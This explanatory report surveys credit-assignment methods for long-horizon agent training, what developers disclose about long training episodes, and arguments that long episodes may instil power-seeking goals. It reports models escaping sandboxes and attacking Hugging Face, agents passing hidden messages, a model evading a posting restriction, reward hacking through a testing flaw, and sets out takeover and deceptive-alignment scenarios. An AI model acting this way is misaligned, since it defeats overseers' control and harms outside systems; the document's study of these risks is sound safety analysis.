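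Self-Credit, a method by Yin and colleagues, combines hindsight with comparisons between rollouts. When the model compacts its history, it also cites the earlier turns that produced important evidence. The algorithm then looks for similar cited turns in other rollouts of the same task. A turn gets extra positive weight if at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite turns like it. Its negative weight can increase if at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones do. If both successful and failed rollouts cite such turns, the successful rollouts get no extra weight for them.

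The most informative baseline is SUPO, which also trains with compaction but gives every turn equal credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 47.0% with the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 36.9% for SUPO, and 40.6% with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 32.1%. When the algorithm reweighted random turns instead of cited ones, accuracy fell to 38.6% with the larger model and 32.5% with the smaller, so most of the gain seems to depend on choosing the right turns. However, the test set has only 83 questions, and the smaller model's 8.5-point gain over SUPO corresponds to about seven of them.

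### Splitting an episode at milestones

Some tasks show visible signs of progress before they end. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, use these signs to cut each episode into segments. In a household task, a milestone might be picking up the right object or finishing heating it. Their method, BEACON, gives each step that leads up to a milestone the reward

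$$r_t = M\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t},$$

where $M$ is the reward for the milestone and $t_k$ is the step that completes it. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the completing step gets the full reward, the step before it 95%, and so on. Steps after the last completed milestone get nothing.

BEACON then subtracts the average reward per step among rollouts that reached the same milestone. It adds the difference to GRPO's advantage, so the final result still counts.

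If heating the egg is a milestone in the kitchen example and $M = 1$, the heating step gets 1 in rollouts 1 and 2, where it comes right after taking the egg. In rollout 3, washing gets 0.95 and heating gets 1, an average of 0.975. Subtracting the average over the three rollouts, 0.992, leaves washing with −0.042 and heating with +0.008, even in the rollout that failed. These values are much smaller in magnitude than GRPO's −1, but they grow with the milestone reward and segment length. In one of the paper's illustrations, GRPO gives −2.50 to every action of a failed episode, while BEACON gives +0.51 to the actions that completed milestones.

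The average includes only rollouts that reached the milestone, so this part of the advantage rewards reaching it quickly more than reaching it at all. The method also assumes that how the model reached a milestone hardly affects what happens afterwards. Rollout 3 violates this assumption. It completed the same milestones as the successful rollouts but failed because washing the egg had used up a step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that time limits can weaken the assumption.

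With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BEACON succeeded on 92.9% of long ALFWorld tasks and GRPO on 53.5%, according to both the paper's abstract and its detailed results. "Long" means that the shortest solution takes more than seven steps, and the figures are the same as those for a single type of task, finding and placing two objects. A rate of 92.9% could come from 13 successes in 14 attempts or 26 in 28, in which case one more failure would lower it by about seven or four points, respectively. Across all ALFWorld tasks, BEACON averaged 91.4% and GRPO 72.8%.

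Ablation experiments show that the choice of milestones matters. Cutting episodes at random points gave 74.2%, hardly better than GRPO, while dropping half of the real milestones still gave 82.8%. When the researchers removed the final result from the advantage, leaving only the milestone part, success fell to 23.4% on ALFWorld but was still 67.9% on WebShop. They suggest that the model had learned actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later.

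Someone has to write the rules that detect milestones. In ALFWorld, the rules match phrases in the environment's replies, while ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, reports subgoals itself. A large software repair provides fewer such signals. Passing one more test may be a milestone, but a good decision about how to restructure the program produces no message.

### Learned process rewards and critics

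A trained model, called a process reward model, can estimate progress where no rule detects it. One way to create its training labels is to stop a solution after each step, let the language model continue from there several times, and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. The process reward model then learns to predict these labels. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) introduced this kind of automatic labelling for mathematics.

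Producing the labels takes a lot of computation in long tasks. Labelling the 240-turn coding episode with nine continuations from each turn, each half an episode long on average, takes as much generation as 1,080 full episodes. The environment also has to restart from every turn. Zhang describes AgentPRM, which avoids this by training a critic with temporal-difference learning, and reports eight times better sample efficiency than labelling by continuations. Like any critic trained this way, it can pass on its own errors.

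Another method in Zhang's survey, SPA-RL, trains a small network to estimate progress as a number between 0 and 1, with the final estimate tied to the actual reward. Each step gets the change in this number. If the estimates run 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 1, the credits are +0.2, +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6. They add up to the final reward of 1, so the network can distribute that reward wrongly but cannot create more of it. IGPO instead uses the change in the logarithm of the estimated probability of success,

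$$c_t = \log P(\text{success} \mid h_{1:t}) - \log P(\text{success} \mid h_{1:t-1}),$$

where $h_{1:t}$ is the history up to turn $t$. Raising the probability from 10% to 20% then earns as much credit as raising it from 40% to 80%. This favours turns that rescue an unpromising episode, but it also makes errors in very small probability estimates costly.

A critic can be more accurate if it has information that the model lacks. During training, SWEET-RL gives its critic the correct answer and the rest of the episode. In the coding example, a critic given the hidden tests could detect at turn 12 that the model has found the right function. The model never receives this information, so it doesn't need it after training.

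Process rewards also give the model more to exploit. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The total is 1.9, but five harmless extra steps with scores of 0.9 would raise it to 6.4 without repairing the bad one. PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning, therefore values a solution by its worst remaining step. The extra steps leave that value at 0.1, which removes the incentive for padding. The method doesn't help when the scorer rates a bad step highly.

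Developers can also score each turn with an exact check where one exists and a model's judgement elsewhere. For example, they can check whether a database query returned the right rows, but a plan usually needs a model to judge it. Zhang reports that one such combination did better than either kind of reward alone. This approach seems sensible for office work and software, where checkable and uncheckable turns alternate.

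### Mixing episode-level and step-level credit

GRPO's single result is noisy but refers to the actual goal. Step-level estimates are more specific but may rest on a few doubtful matches. GiGPO combines the two in the same proportion everywhere, whereas *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes varying the proportion from step to step. Its method, GACA, uses

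$$A_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\,A^E + \lambda_t\,A_t^{S}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\{0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1\}.$$

The score $c_t$ measures how surprising the model's output was at that step. It is the average negative log-probability of the output's tokens, divided by its average over the episode's steps. A step of average surprise has $c_t = 1$ and $\lambda_t = 0.75$. A step twice as surprising gets all its credit from the same-state comparison.

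For rollout 3 of the kitchen example with $\lambda_t = 0.75$, the formula gives −1.31 for washing the egg and −0.25 for each of the two steps after it. If washing was twice as surprising as the average step, it gets the full −1.41. The rationale is that a model is often uncertain where several actions are possible, and the choice between them may affect the result. The link between uncertainty and effect on the result is loose, since a model can also be uncertain about wording that makes no difference.

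The ALFWorld experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model include unusually good controls. GACA reached a success rate of 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mix of episode-level and step-level credit, 85.9% for episode-level credit alone and 84.6% for step-level credit alone. Randomly shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each episode lowered GACA's success rate to 88.5%, so the adaptive rule seems to assign useful weights to the steps. Its calculations add only 0.09 seconds to a training update of about 372 seconds.

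GACA and HCAPO treat predictability in almost opposite ways. GACA relies more on local evidence when an action was surprising, while HCAPO's ratio is higher for actions that look predictable in hindsight. Both do well on the same benchmark, so good results there are weak evidence for either method's explanation of why it works.

### Results on short tasks with small models

The table compares the published success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters, in percent.

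| Method | Source of the additional signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | Rollouts that share a state | 90.8 | 75.2 |
| HCAPO | The known result | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| BEACON | Milestones | 94.5 | 79.7 |
| GACA | Shared states, weighted by surprise | 98.2 | 83.6 |

The table is not a reliable ranking of the methods. The GRPO figures for HCAPO, BEACON and GACA are identical to the decimal, and GACA's developers say they took theirs from the GiGPO paper. Wang and colleagues say they trained all methods with identical configurations, but the match suggests they copied the GRPO figures too. Wang and colleagues also allowed 30 steps per ALFWorld episode, while GACA's developers allowed 50. For GiGPO on WebShop, Wang and colleagues list 72.8%, while GACA's developers quote 75.2% from the GiGPO paper and 77.8% from a later paper that allowed 30 steps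 instead of 15.

In GACA's control experiment, a version with only episode-level credit, which is close to GRPO in principle, reached 85.9% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, compared with the published 72.8% for GRPO. More than half of GACA's apparent 24-point lead over GRPO disappears when both kinds of credit get the same training. That training ran for 300 updates, and the reported result comes from the best checkpoint, which the researchers chose by its score on the evaluation tasks. After 150 updates, GACA had reached 92.2%.

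Most of these results also come from one training run each. BEACON used one random seed, and GACA's margins of error come from repeated evaluations of one trained model per size. Zhang found repeated training runs in only 9 of the 27 agent papers and 1 of the 15 reasoning papers that he examined in full.

The tasks are short compared with software work. WebShop episodes end after 15 steps, and many ALFWorld tasks can be solved in seven steps or fewer. Zhang estimates that episodes in these environments typically contain 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 to 500,000 or more for SWE-bench. He reports that researchers have tested credit assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns. The Self-Credit experiments use slightly longer episodes, averaging about 40 turns, and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

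The difference in running time is even greater. BEACON's entire ALFWorld training took about ten hours on eight graphics processors. It consisted of 150 updates, so generating the 128 episodes for each update and training on them took about four minutes. None of these experiments shows that a method works on episodes lasting hours. Dividing credit could help more in such episodes, because each has more steps for a single result to cover, but exact state matches should be rarer and steps harder to judge in hindsight.

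### The case for plain outcome rewards

An outcome reward is based directly on the result the developer wants. It may be noisy for each step, but more rollouts reduce the noise, whereas they do not correct a process reward that systematically favours the wrong steps. Giving every step equal credit for the outcome also requires no milestone rules, matching states or second model to maintain while the first one changes. If a developer can run thousands of episodes in parallel, this simplicity may matter more than a better credit estimate from each one.

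Published large-scale training gives this view some support. DeepSeek attributed its gains to better tasks rather than a new algorithm, and CompactionRL worked with a final task reward even on very long episodes. These cases show that training can succeed without step-level rewards, but neither compared the two approaches at the same scale, so training might have done better with them. BEACON collapsed to 23.4% without the final result, which is more direct evidence that local credit can't simply replace the outcome.

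With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can run more rollouts and assign credit crudely, or run fewer and assign it precisely. Zhang found no paper that compares these options systematically, and conjectures that precise credit becomes the better choice as episodes get longer. This fits the experiments by Fu and colleagues, in which outcome rewards fell behind only on the longer chains of maths problems.

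The time a rollout takes and the model's success rate probably matter as much as the number of steps. If an episode takes ten minutes and succeeds a third of the time, a hundred more attempts take about 17 machine-hours and will contain many successes. If it takes ten hours and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a hundred more would take 1,000 machine-hours and most likely produce no successes. Hindsight on successful episodes and same-state comparison also need successes, so they don't help in that case. Milestones or other partial rewards can still provide a signal.

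### When the outcome is months away

For some tasks, such as forecasting an election three months ahead, the developer can't wait for even one result. If training always rewards answers within a month, the model never gets feedback on the accuracy of forecasts that look further ahead. It may learn to make them sound convincing, because a judge scores them before the outcome is known.

*Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a chain of shorter predictions. To forecast an election decided in November, the model predicts on 7 August what it will say on 7 September about its own October forecast. On 7 September, it predicts what it will say on 7 October, when it forecasts the election result. Each forecast earns a reward for how well it predicted the next one, except the last, which is scored against the actual result.

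Suppose the August, September and October forecasts that a candidate will win are 50%, 60% and 80%, and the candidate wins. If the penalty is the squared difference between each forecast and the next, or between the last forecast and the outcome, the three penalties are $(0.6 - 0.5)^2 = 0.01$, 0.04 and 0.04. The developer can use the first penalty in September, two months before the election.

The incentive works backwards from the end. In October, the best forecast is the true probability of victory given what is known then. In September, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible October forecasts,

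$$P_{\text{Sep}} = \mathbb{E}[P_{\text{Oct}} \mid \text{what is known in September}],$$

which equals the probability of victory given what is known in September. The same argument covers August. This is temporal-difference learning with no discounting and no reward before the last step. The forecasts play the part of the critic, and a month replaces a single action.

Errors can pass along the chain in the same way as a critic's errors. If the model adds 5 percentage points too many at each of three links, the August forecast ends up 15 points too high. Training should reduce this bias because the error at each link can be measured, but the correction has to start at the link that is compared with the real result. Until the correction reaches the September forecast, training only teaches the model to match its August forecast to a biased one.

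Arun presents the idea mainly as a way to get honest answers from a model that already forecasts well but cares only about rewards it will receive soon. The post contains no experiments. The proposal requires that the developer still controls the rewards when the final result arrives, that the model expects the developer to follow through, and that the forecast doesn't influence the event. For example, publishing a forecast that a rival laboratory will speed up its work could cause the laboratory to do so.

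Using these forecasts to train a model that acts is harder. For example, if a model manages a research project for six months, a second model could each week forecast the project's success, and the change in its forecast could serve as the weekly reward. The first model would learn to raise the forecast, by doing good research or by making the project look promising. Arun warns that recursive forecasts become much less reliable once another model trains against them, partly because that model could learn to tamper with the measurement of the final result.

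## What developers disclose about training on long tasks

Chaining forecasts over several months is only a proposal so far. Outsiders learn which long episodes developers already train on mostly from what the developers publish. For any system, a reader would want to know whether the developer used reinforcement learning, whether the tasks involved many turns of tool use, how long the episodes were and in what unit, when the reward arrived, and what share of training these episodes made up.

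A developer could fully describe its training on long tasks in a few sentences. It might write, for example, that it spent a fifth of its training compute on reinforcement learning and half of that on software tasks. It might then say that the software episodes had a median length of 80 turns, that 5% of them ran beyond 300 turns, and that the only reward came from tests at the end. OpenAI published several long posts about its training and safeguards in the summer of 2026, but they contain no such numbers.

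Partial disclosures are easy to misread. If a developer allows up to 300 turns per episode, the average could still be 15. A "share of training" also depends on what one counts. Suppose a training run has 1,000 coding episodes of 180,000 tokens each and 100,000 maths answers of 2,000 tokens each. The coding episodes make up 1% of the episodes but 47% of the tokens. If pretraining used trillions of tokens, those coding tokens are a tiny fraction of all the text the model learned from.

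### Tool use in OpenAI's training

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. According to its training section, they produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and learn to recognise mistakes. The section does not disclose how long episodes last, when rewards are given or what share of training is spent on long tasks.

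This description would apply equally to a model trained only on maths problems with a single reply and to one trained on 240-turn software repairs. OpenAI used nearly the same paragraph in its 2025 system card for the o3 and o4-mini models, so readers can't tell from the wording how training changed between the two releases.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reinforcement learning among the company's "big bets" and mentions "targeted training for professional environments". The second phrase suggests practice with documents, spreadsheets and other office tools. But OpenAI doesn't say whether this training used reinforcement learning, and a model can also learn office work by imitating recorded examples.

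OpenAI disclosed more about its training when it had to explain a security incident. In July 2026, several of its models escaped their isolation during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced part of the behaviour to training. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model called Internal Model 1, one of several models for which OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs in May and June.

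For some training and evaluation tasks, OpenAI gives the model a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that carries out its actions, such as editing a presentation. The models in these runs worked in such environments, many of them without internet access. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another as files in the internal service that supplied software packages. In the first message, on 12 May, an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had found a missing file. Leaving such messages requires an agent to act, see the result and act again, so Internal Model 1 clearly trained on multi-turn tool tasks.

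The evidence for Astra is less direct. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets new monitoring rules for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The rules imply that OpenAI trains its strongest models with this method. OpenAI also says that some of Astra's training stopped while it strengthened the isolation of its research environments, which matters most when a model can run code. None of these statements describes the tasks used to train the released version of Astra.

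According to the newsletter *AI Roundup 145*, OpenAI earlier described its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "significantly better" at "long-horizon reasoning" and as its first model trained for Windows environments. The Windows training presumably involved commands and their results. But "long-horizon reasoning" describes the finished model's abilities, and the claim doesn't include the length of the training tasks.

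Suppliers of training environments provide some evidence about other laboratories. Chengxi Taylor of General Reasoning said in the talk reported by AI Engineer that frontier laboratories use her company's platform, OpenReward, which offered more than 350 environments at the time. She didn't name the laboratories in the talk, and they could be using the environments to test models rather than train them. She also has a commercial interest in the platform's popularity.

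### How to count when agents share the work

OpenAI also trains models, in a fraction of its samples, to delegate parts of a task to other agents, which can communicate with one another through a collaboration tool. Delegation makes the length of an episode harder to state.

Suppose a lead agent takes 20 turns and hands parts of the task to ten helpers, which work at the same time for 30 turns each. The episode contains 320 turns, but if the lead agent waits for the helpers, the longest sequence of turns in which each depends on the one before is only 50. The total is a better measure of the compute needed to generate the episode, and the longest sequence is a better measure of the delay between an early decision and the final reward. If a developer reports only "320 turns", readers can't tell whether the episode was like this one or had a single agent working alone, which is a quite different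 learning problem.

Developers' disclosures also include indirect evidence of long training episodes, though it is hard to interpret. OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents exchanged information without the collaboration tool. These exchanges often began with a note that one agent had left for itself in an outside system. Such notes are more useful when an agent's work doesn't fit in its context window, but the agent might also have learned the habit from text written by human programmers or from training tasks that included note-taking.

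### When the reward arrives

One of OpenAI's examples of cheating partly shows how it rewards tool use. A model had to recreate a software package. It used a flaw in its testing interface to reach the original program, copied the program into its submission and received a high reward. The reward evidently depended on the submitted result. OpenAI doesn't say how many turns the attempt took, or whether the model also received smaller rewards along the way.

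OpenAI uses language models as graders in at least part of its training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a mistake in which OpenAI's graders scored models' written reasoning. It describes graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which help determine the reward for the trajectory (the record of the whole episode). This is consistent with a single reward at the end of the episode, but a developer could also divide the score among the steps using a credit assignment method.

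After the incident, OpenAI said it was expanding the use of graders that score how a model completed its task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This changes what the reward measures, but may not change when it arrives. For example, a grader can read all 240 turns of a coding episode after it ends, detect an attempt to steal a password at turn 40 and lower the episode's only score. The feedback delay for that attempt is still 200 turns.

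### A model for long-running tasks

OpenAI came closest to describing training on long tasks in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. The post concerns an internal model that had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI says it trained the model "for long-running tasks" and designed it to work on its own for very long periods.

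During limited use inside OpenAI, the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one test, it had to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, following the benchmark's general instructions. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and later restored limited access.

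OpenAI also reports in the post that its models were worse at remembering instructions on "long rollouts". Training the model to do this better produced one that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". This does not confirm that the model trained on long rollouts, because OpenAI uses the word "rollout" loosely. A footnote in the same post applies it to replays of sessions from internal use, so the long rollouts where OpenAI noticed the problem may have been ordinary working sessions or tests.

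A developer could teach a model to remember instructions without generating any long episodes. For example, it could give the model a recorded 500,000-token session that begins with an instruction to post results only to Slack, ask for the next command, and reward the model if that command follows the instruction. The model would have to use a very long context, but the episode would last one turn and the reward would come immediately. The post doesn't rule out this method, and it doesn't say that the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

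By late August, OpenAI was developing new training environments for what it calls "alignment over long tasks". These are meant to teach models to keep to their original task and permissions even after they find new tools or exposed passwords, or meet other agents that try to persuade them otherwise. This is clearer evidence that OpenAI intends to train on long tasks, but it doesn't say how many turns or hours the tasks last.

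### Working time and training length

OpenAI writes in its July post that the actions of long-running models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", so it isn't enough to check individual actions while a model is at work. These durations refer to sessions with a finished model and don't indicate how long the training episodes lasted.

In the Hugging Face incident, an even clearer case, the models were attempting ExploitGym, an evaluation that requires them to exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI, some agents continued attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right text, on the mistaken assumption that the grader required more. A single attempt could therefore last for days, although OpenAI had not designed it to take that long. A model can persist for days without having trained on an episode of that length.

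Software around a model can extend its working time too. In Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search its earlier windows. A long project can then consist of many stretches, each no longer than those the model was trained on. A large context window is also poor evidence of training on long tasks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These are limits on how customers can use the model.

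Working time can even fall as ability rises. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and scored 65.7%, while Astra took about 40 minutes and scored 72.6%. There is no evidence that Astra trained on shorter tasks, though working time alone would suggest that it did.

Internal Model 1's reinforcement learning run began in May at the earliest, and the model was already taking part in the cybersecurity evaluation by 8 July, so no episode in that run can have lasted more than 68 days. If the run consisted of 400 updates, OpenAI would have needed to make one about every four hours. An episode could then last about 33 hours with a maximum lag of eight updates, the limit General Reasoning normally considers acceptable.

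OpenAI has not confirmed the 400 updates or the limit of eight. Longer episodes would have been possible with fewer updates, or with a critic that provides a learning signal before an episode ends. OpenAI also refers to a training run that "contributed to" the model, so earlier training may have used different settings. Still, given the dates, the model is unlikely to have learned mainly from episodes that lasted several weeks.

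### Rohin Shah's "week or a month"

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published on 2 June 2026, Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave one of the few public figures for the length of training episodes. The written introduction by the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, says that "we're not running reinforcement learning over year-long trajectories" and that "for now, we're running it over a week at most". As worded there, the figure sounds like a disclosure about current practice.

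In the transcript, Shah was responding to the argument that developers might accidentally train models to deceive them. He said that "we're not going to do" reinforcement learning on one-year trajectories, and that "maybe" it would be "over a week or a month at most". The introduction appears to paraphrase this, turning an expectation about the future into a statement about the present and dropping both the "maybe" and the month. Shah added that a model would learn to seek a high score after a week "or whatever the time horizon actually was", so the exact length seems not to have mattered much to his argument.

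He didn't say who "we" are. Just before this, he used the same word for developers who might accidentally train models to deceive, a group that isn't limited to his employer. He had also stressed at the start that his opinions were his own and not those of Google or Google DeepMind. Later, though, he clearly used "we" to mean his own company when he described evaluations for dangerous weapons knowledge and compared outside evaluators' information security with Google's. In the remark about training, "we" most naturally means AI developers in general, but this isn't certain from the transcript.

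The remark is also older than its publication date suggests. In a comment added to the recording, Wiblin explains that Shah had discussed Anthropic's safety policy before the company released the policy's third version in February 2026. The conversation therefore took place no later than that month, which was months before OpenAI began its May and June training runs and well before it released Astra.

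A language model writing without a break at 50 tokens a second would produce about 30 million tokens in a week, enough to fill a million-token context window 30 times. At that speed, the longest episodes in Li and colleagues' experiments with compaction, at nearly 320,000 tokens, would take less than two hours. But a model that spends most of a week-long episode waiting for laboratory results or for other programs to finish might write only a few thousand tokens.

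Even as an upper limit, "a week or a month at most" gives little information about the length of a typical episode. A developer whose longest episodes last a week could use ten-minute episodes for nearly everything else. The upper limit also affects how quickly training can proceed. If a rollout can be no more than eight updates out of date, month-long episodes allow only about 97 updates a year, compared with just over 400 for week-long ones.

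Shah's original statement and OpenAI's July post are compatible. Shah allowed for a month, and OpenAI's "even weeks" described how long a model can work after training. Neither gives the length of a particular model's training episodes. Some readers have seen a conflict between the post and the "week at most" of the podcast introduction, and have wondered whether OpenAI trains on longer episodes than Shah assumed.

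### How much of the training is reinforcement learning

Public figures on the share of training devoted to reinforcement learning are just as incomplete. Axios (2026) reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train Astra, in its largest training run so far. Readers can't tell from the number of processors how the company divided their time between pretraining and reinforcement learning, or between short and long tasks.

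OpenAI treats reinforcement learning as a large undertaking of its own. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The company says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted that run on 28 August. It describes the larger runs it held back as training for future versions of Astra, so their size isn't evidence about the version released on 3 September.

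Outside analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) go further, arguing in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains in ability were coming from greater spending on reinforcement learning. Their main example is OpenAI, which they say used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If that is right, the improvements between those models came from whatever OpenAI did after pretraining.

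This still wouldn't give the share of compute, since a small amount of effective training can produce a large gain. It also wouldn't separate long tool-use episodes from single replies to maths questions. The claim dates from January 2026, so it can't cover Astra, which may have a different base model.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published some of the company's internal training curves, according to the Arabic news article *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (Elbadil, 2026). He also called on AI companies to adopt perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common safety metric. Wider reporting of perplexity could make progress in pretraining easier to compare, but it would not show how many turns a model's reinforcement learning episodes lasted.

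### What open-weight developers publish

Developers that release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, often publish more about their methods. The developers of GLM-5.2 used Li and colleagues' training with compaction and Hou and colleagues' training on single rollouts, both described earlier. Both methods train the model on long episodes of tool use, with a reward at the end of the task.

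Episodes in the compaction experiments could be up to nearly 320,000 tokens long. That is roughly 156 turns at about 2,050 tokens per turn, the average in the software set-up from Zhang's survey.

The limit comes from experiments with other models, and GLM-5.2 may have trained with a larger window or more summaries. Readers would need the settings of the final run to work out its training horizon, and ideally the distribution of episode lengths as well as the limit.

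DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash, the company's latest model in Elbadil's November overview, focuses on how its agents build and inspect coding tasks. This description covers multi-turn tool use in training and shows that the grader runs tests on the finished code.

Prime Intellect released the open model INTELLECT-3 along with its training software, the full recipe and a wide collection of environments. According to the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, the company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base and trained it first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, using up to 512 Nvidia H200 processors. It built the training software for asynchronous runs with multi-turn tool use.

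Published environments let outsiders check details that they can't check from a written description. An outsider can look up the turn limit in the code, see when the program calculates the reward, and run the released model to measure how many turns it takes. These episodes won't have the same lengths as those from training, because the model was changing throughout the run. But if the code ends every attempt after 50 turns, for instance, no training episode in that environment can have been longer.

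### Systems compared

Several developers released stronger models in the autumn of 2026. According to TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, three new versions of Google's Gemini 4 between 10 and 18 November, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Meta had released its Muse Wonder models earlier. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 then overtook Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks.

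These reports give prices, context windows and scores, none of which answers the five questions about training. A new version number doesn't show whether the developer reused an earlier training method, trained for longer or changed the tasks, so OpenAI's September statements about Astra may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

In the table, "not disclosed" means the training descriptions discussed above do not answer the question. "Not checked" means the developer's technical documents may contain an answer.

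| System | Reinforcement learning | Multi-turn tool tasks | Episode length | When the reward arrives | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Implied by OpenAI's monitoring rules | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Not disclosed | After submission in one example; otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's long-running model (July 2026) | Implied | Implied | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
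| GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | Up to nearly 320,000 tokens in related experiments; final run not checked | At the end of the task in those experiments | Not checked |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | Yes | Not checked | Tests check the finished code; exact timing not checked | Not checked |
| INTELLECT-3 | Yes | Training software built for them | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| OpenAI's deep research, Codex models and GPT-6.2 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
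| Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Gemini 4, Muse Wonder and Grok | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked; Shah's remark names no system | Not checked | Not checked |
| Kimi, MiniMax, MiMo and Qwen4-Max | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

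## What long training episodes may do to a system's goals

People concerned with AI risk care about the length of training episodes because it may affect a model's goals as well as its abilities. In a long episode, a model can raise its final score by gathering resources, avoiding interruption or hiding its faults, and training reinforces whatever raised the score. These tendencies may persist outside training, where the model's actions have real consequences.

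### When preparation pays off

Suppose a model completes one unit of work per turn, but can first spend 20 turns getting access to a second machine and then complete two units per turn. In a 30-turn episode, it completes 20 units this way instead of 30. In a 240-turn episode, it completes 440 instead of 240. Getting the second machine increases the total in any episode longer than 40 turns.

Longer episodes also give a model more to gain from avoiding interruption, for example by disabling the stop command. If a supervisor has a 0.5% chance of stopping the work at each turn, a 10-turn episode has a 95% chance of reaching its end, but a 240-turn episode has only a 30% chance.

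*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) connects such behaviour to an older idea that some intermediate aims, such as money, tools, allies and survival, help with almost any final goal. It cites a theorem that for randomly chosen reward functions, the best policy tends to move towards states that are valuable under many reward functions. The theorem concerns optimal policies in a mathematical setting, so it doesn't show that a trained language model will behave this way.

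Training can reinforce a strategy such as acquiring extra machines or evading a supervisor only if the model tries it and the grader doesn't penalise it. Many training environments offer no opportunity to do either. The argument that training reinforces hiding faults is stronger, because every environment has some way of scoring the work, and graders make mistakes.

### From habits to goals

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* imagines a company that trains a single model, Alex, on many kinds of computer work. Training pushes Alex to maximise its reward up to the end of each episode. Human judges make systematic errors, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honest work, and Alex understands its training well enough to find those cases. It therefore behaves well except where it can manipulate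 the judges without their noticing. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

Later, many copies of Alex work in the real world, and people quickly lose track of the details and lose control of the copies. Cotra argues that Alex's best strategy is then to seize control of its rewards. Punishing failed attempts would probably teach it to be more patient. She considers a takeover more likely than not if companies race ahead, this kind of training scales far enough, and developers take only basic precautions. She assumed the first and last of these conditions for discussion, without claiming that they were true.

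Ngo and colleagues explain how a goal might outlast the training that produced it. They expect a model to be more likely to learn a goal if pursuing it consistently coincides with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so acquiring resources could become a goal in itself. In one small experiment they cite, an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Keys were scarce during training, but when they became plentiful, the agent kept collecting them long after it had enough for the boxes.

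A model with a long-term goal could also keep training from correcting that goal. Suppose the goal conflicts with the developer's. If the model plans only one step ahead, it acts on the goal during training and scores badly, and training changes the goal. But a model that plans far ahead can do what the developer wants until training ends, so training has nothing to correct. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They mention an experiment in which researchers deliberately made models behave well in training and badly afterwards. The models often kept this pattern through safety training, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

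### A proposed ban on long-term planning agents

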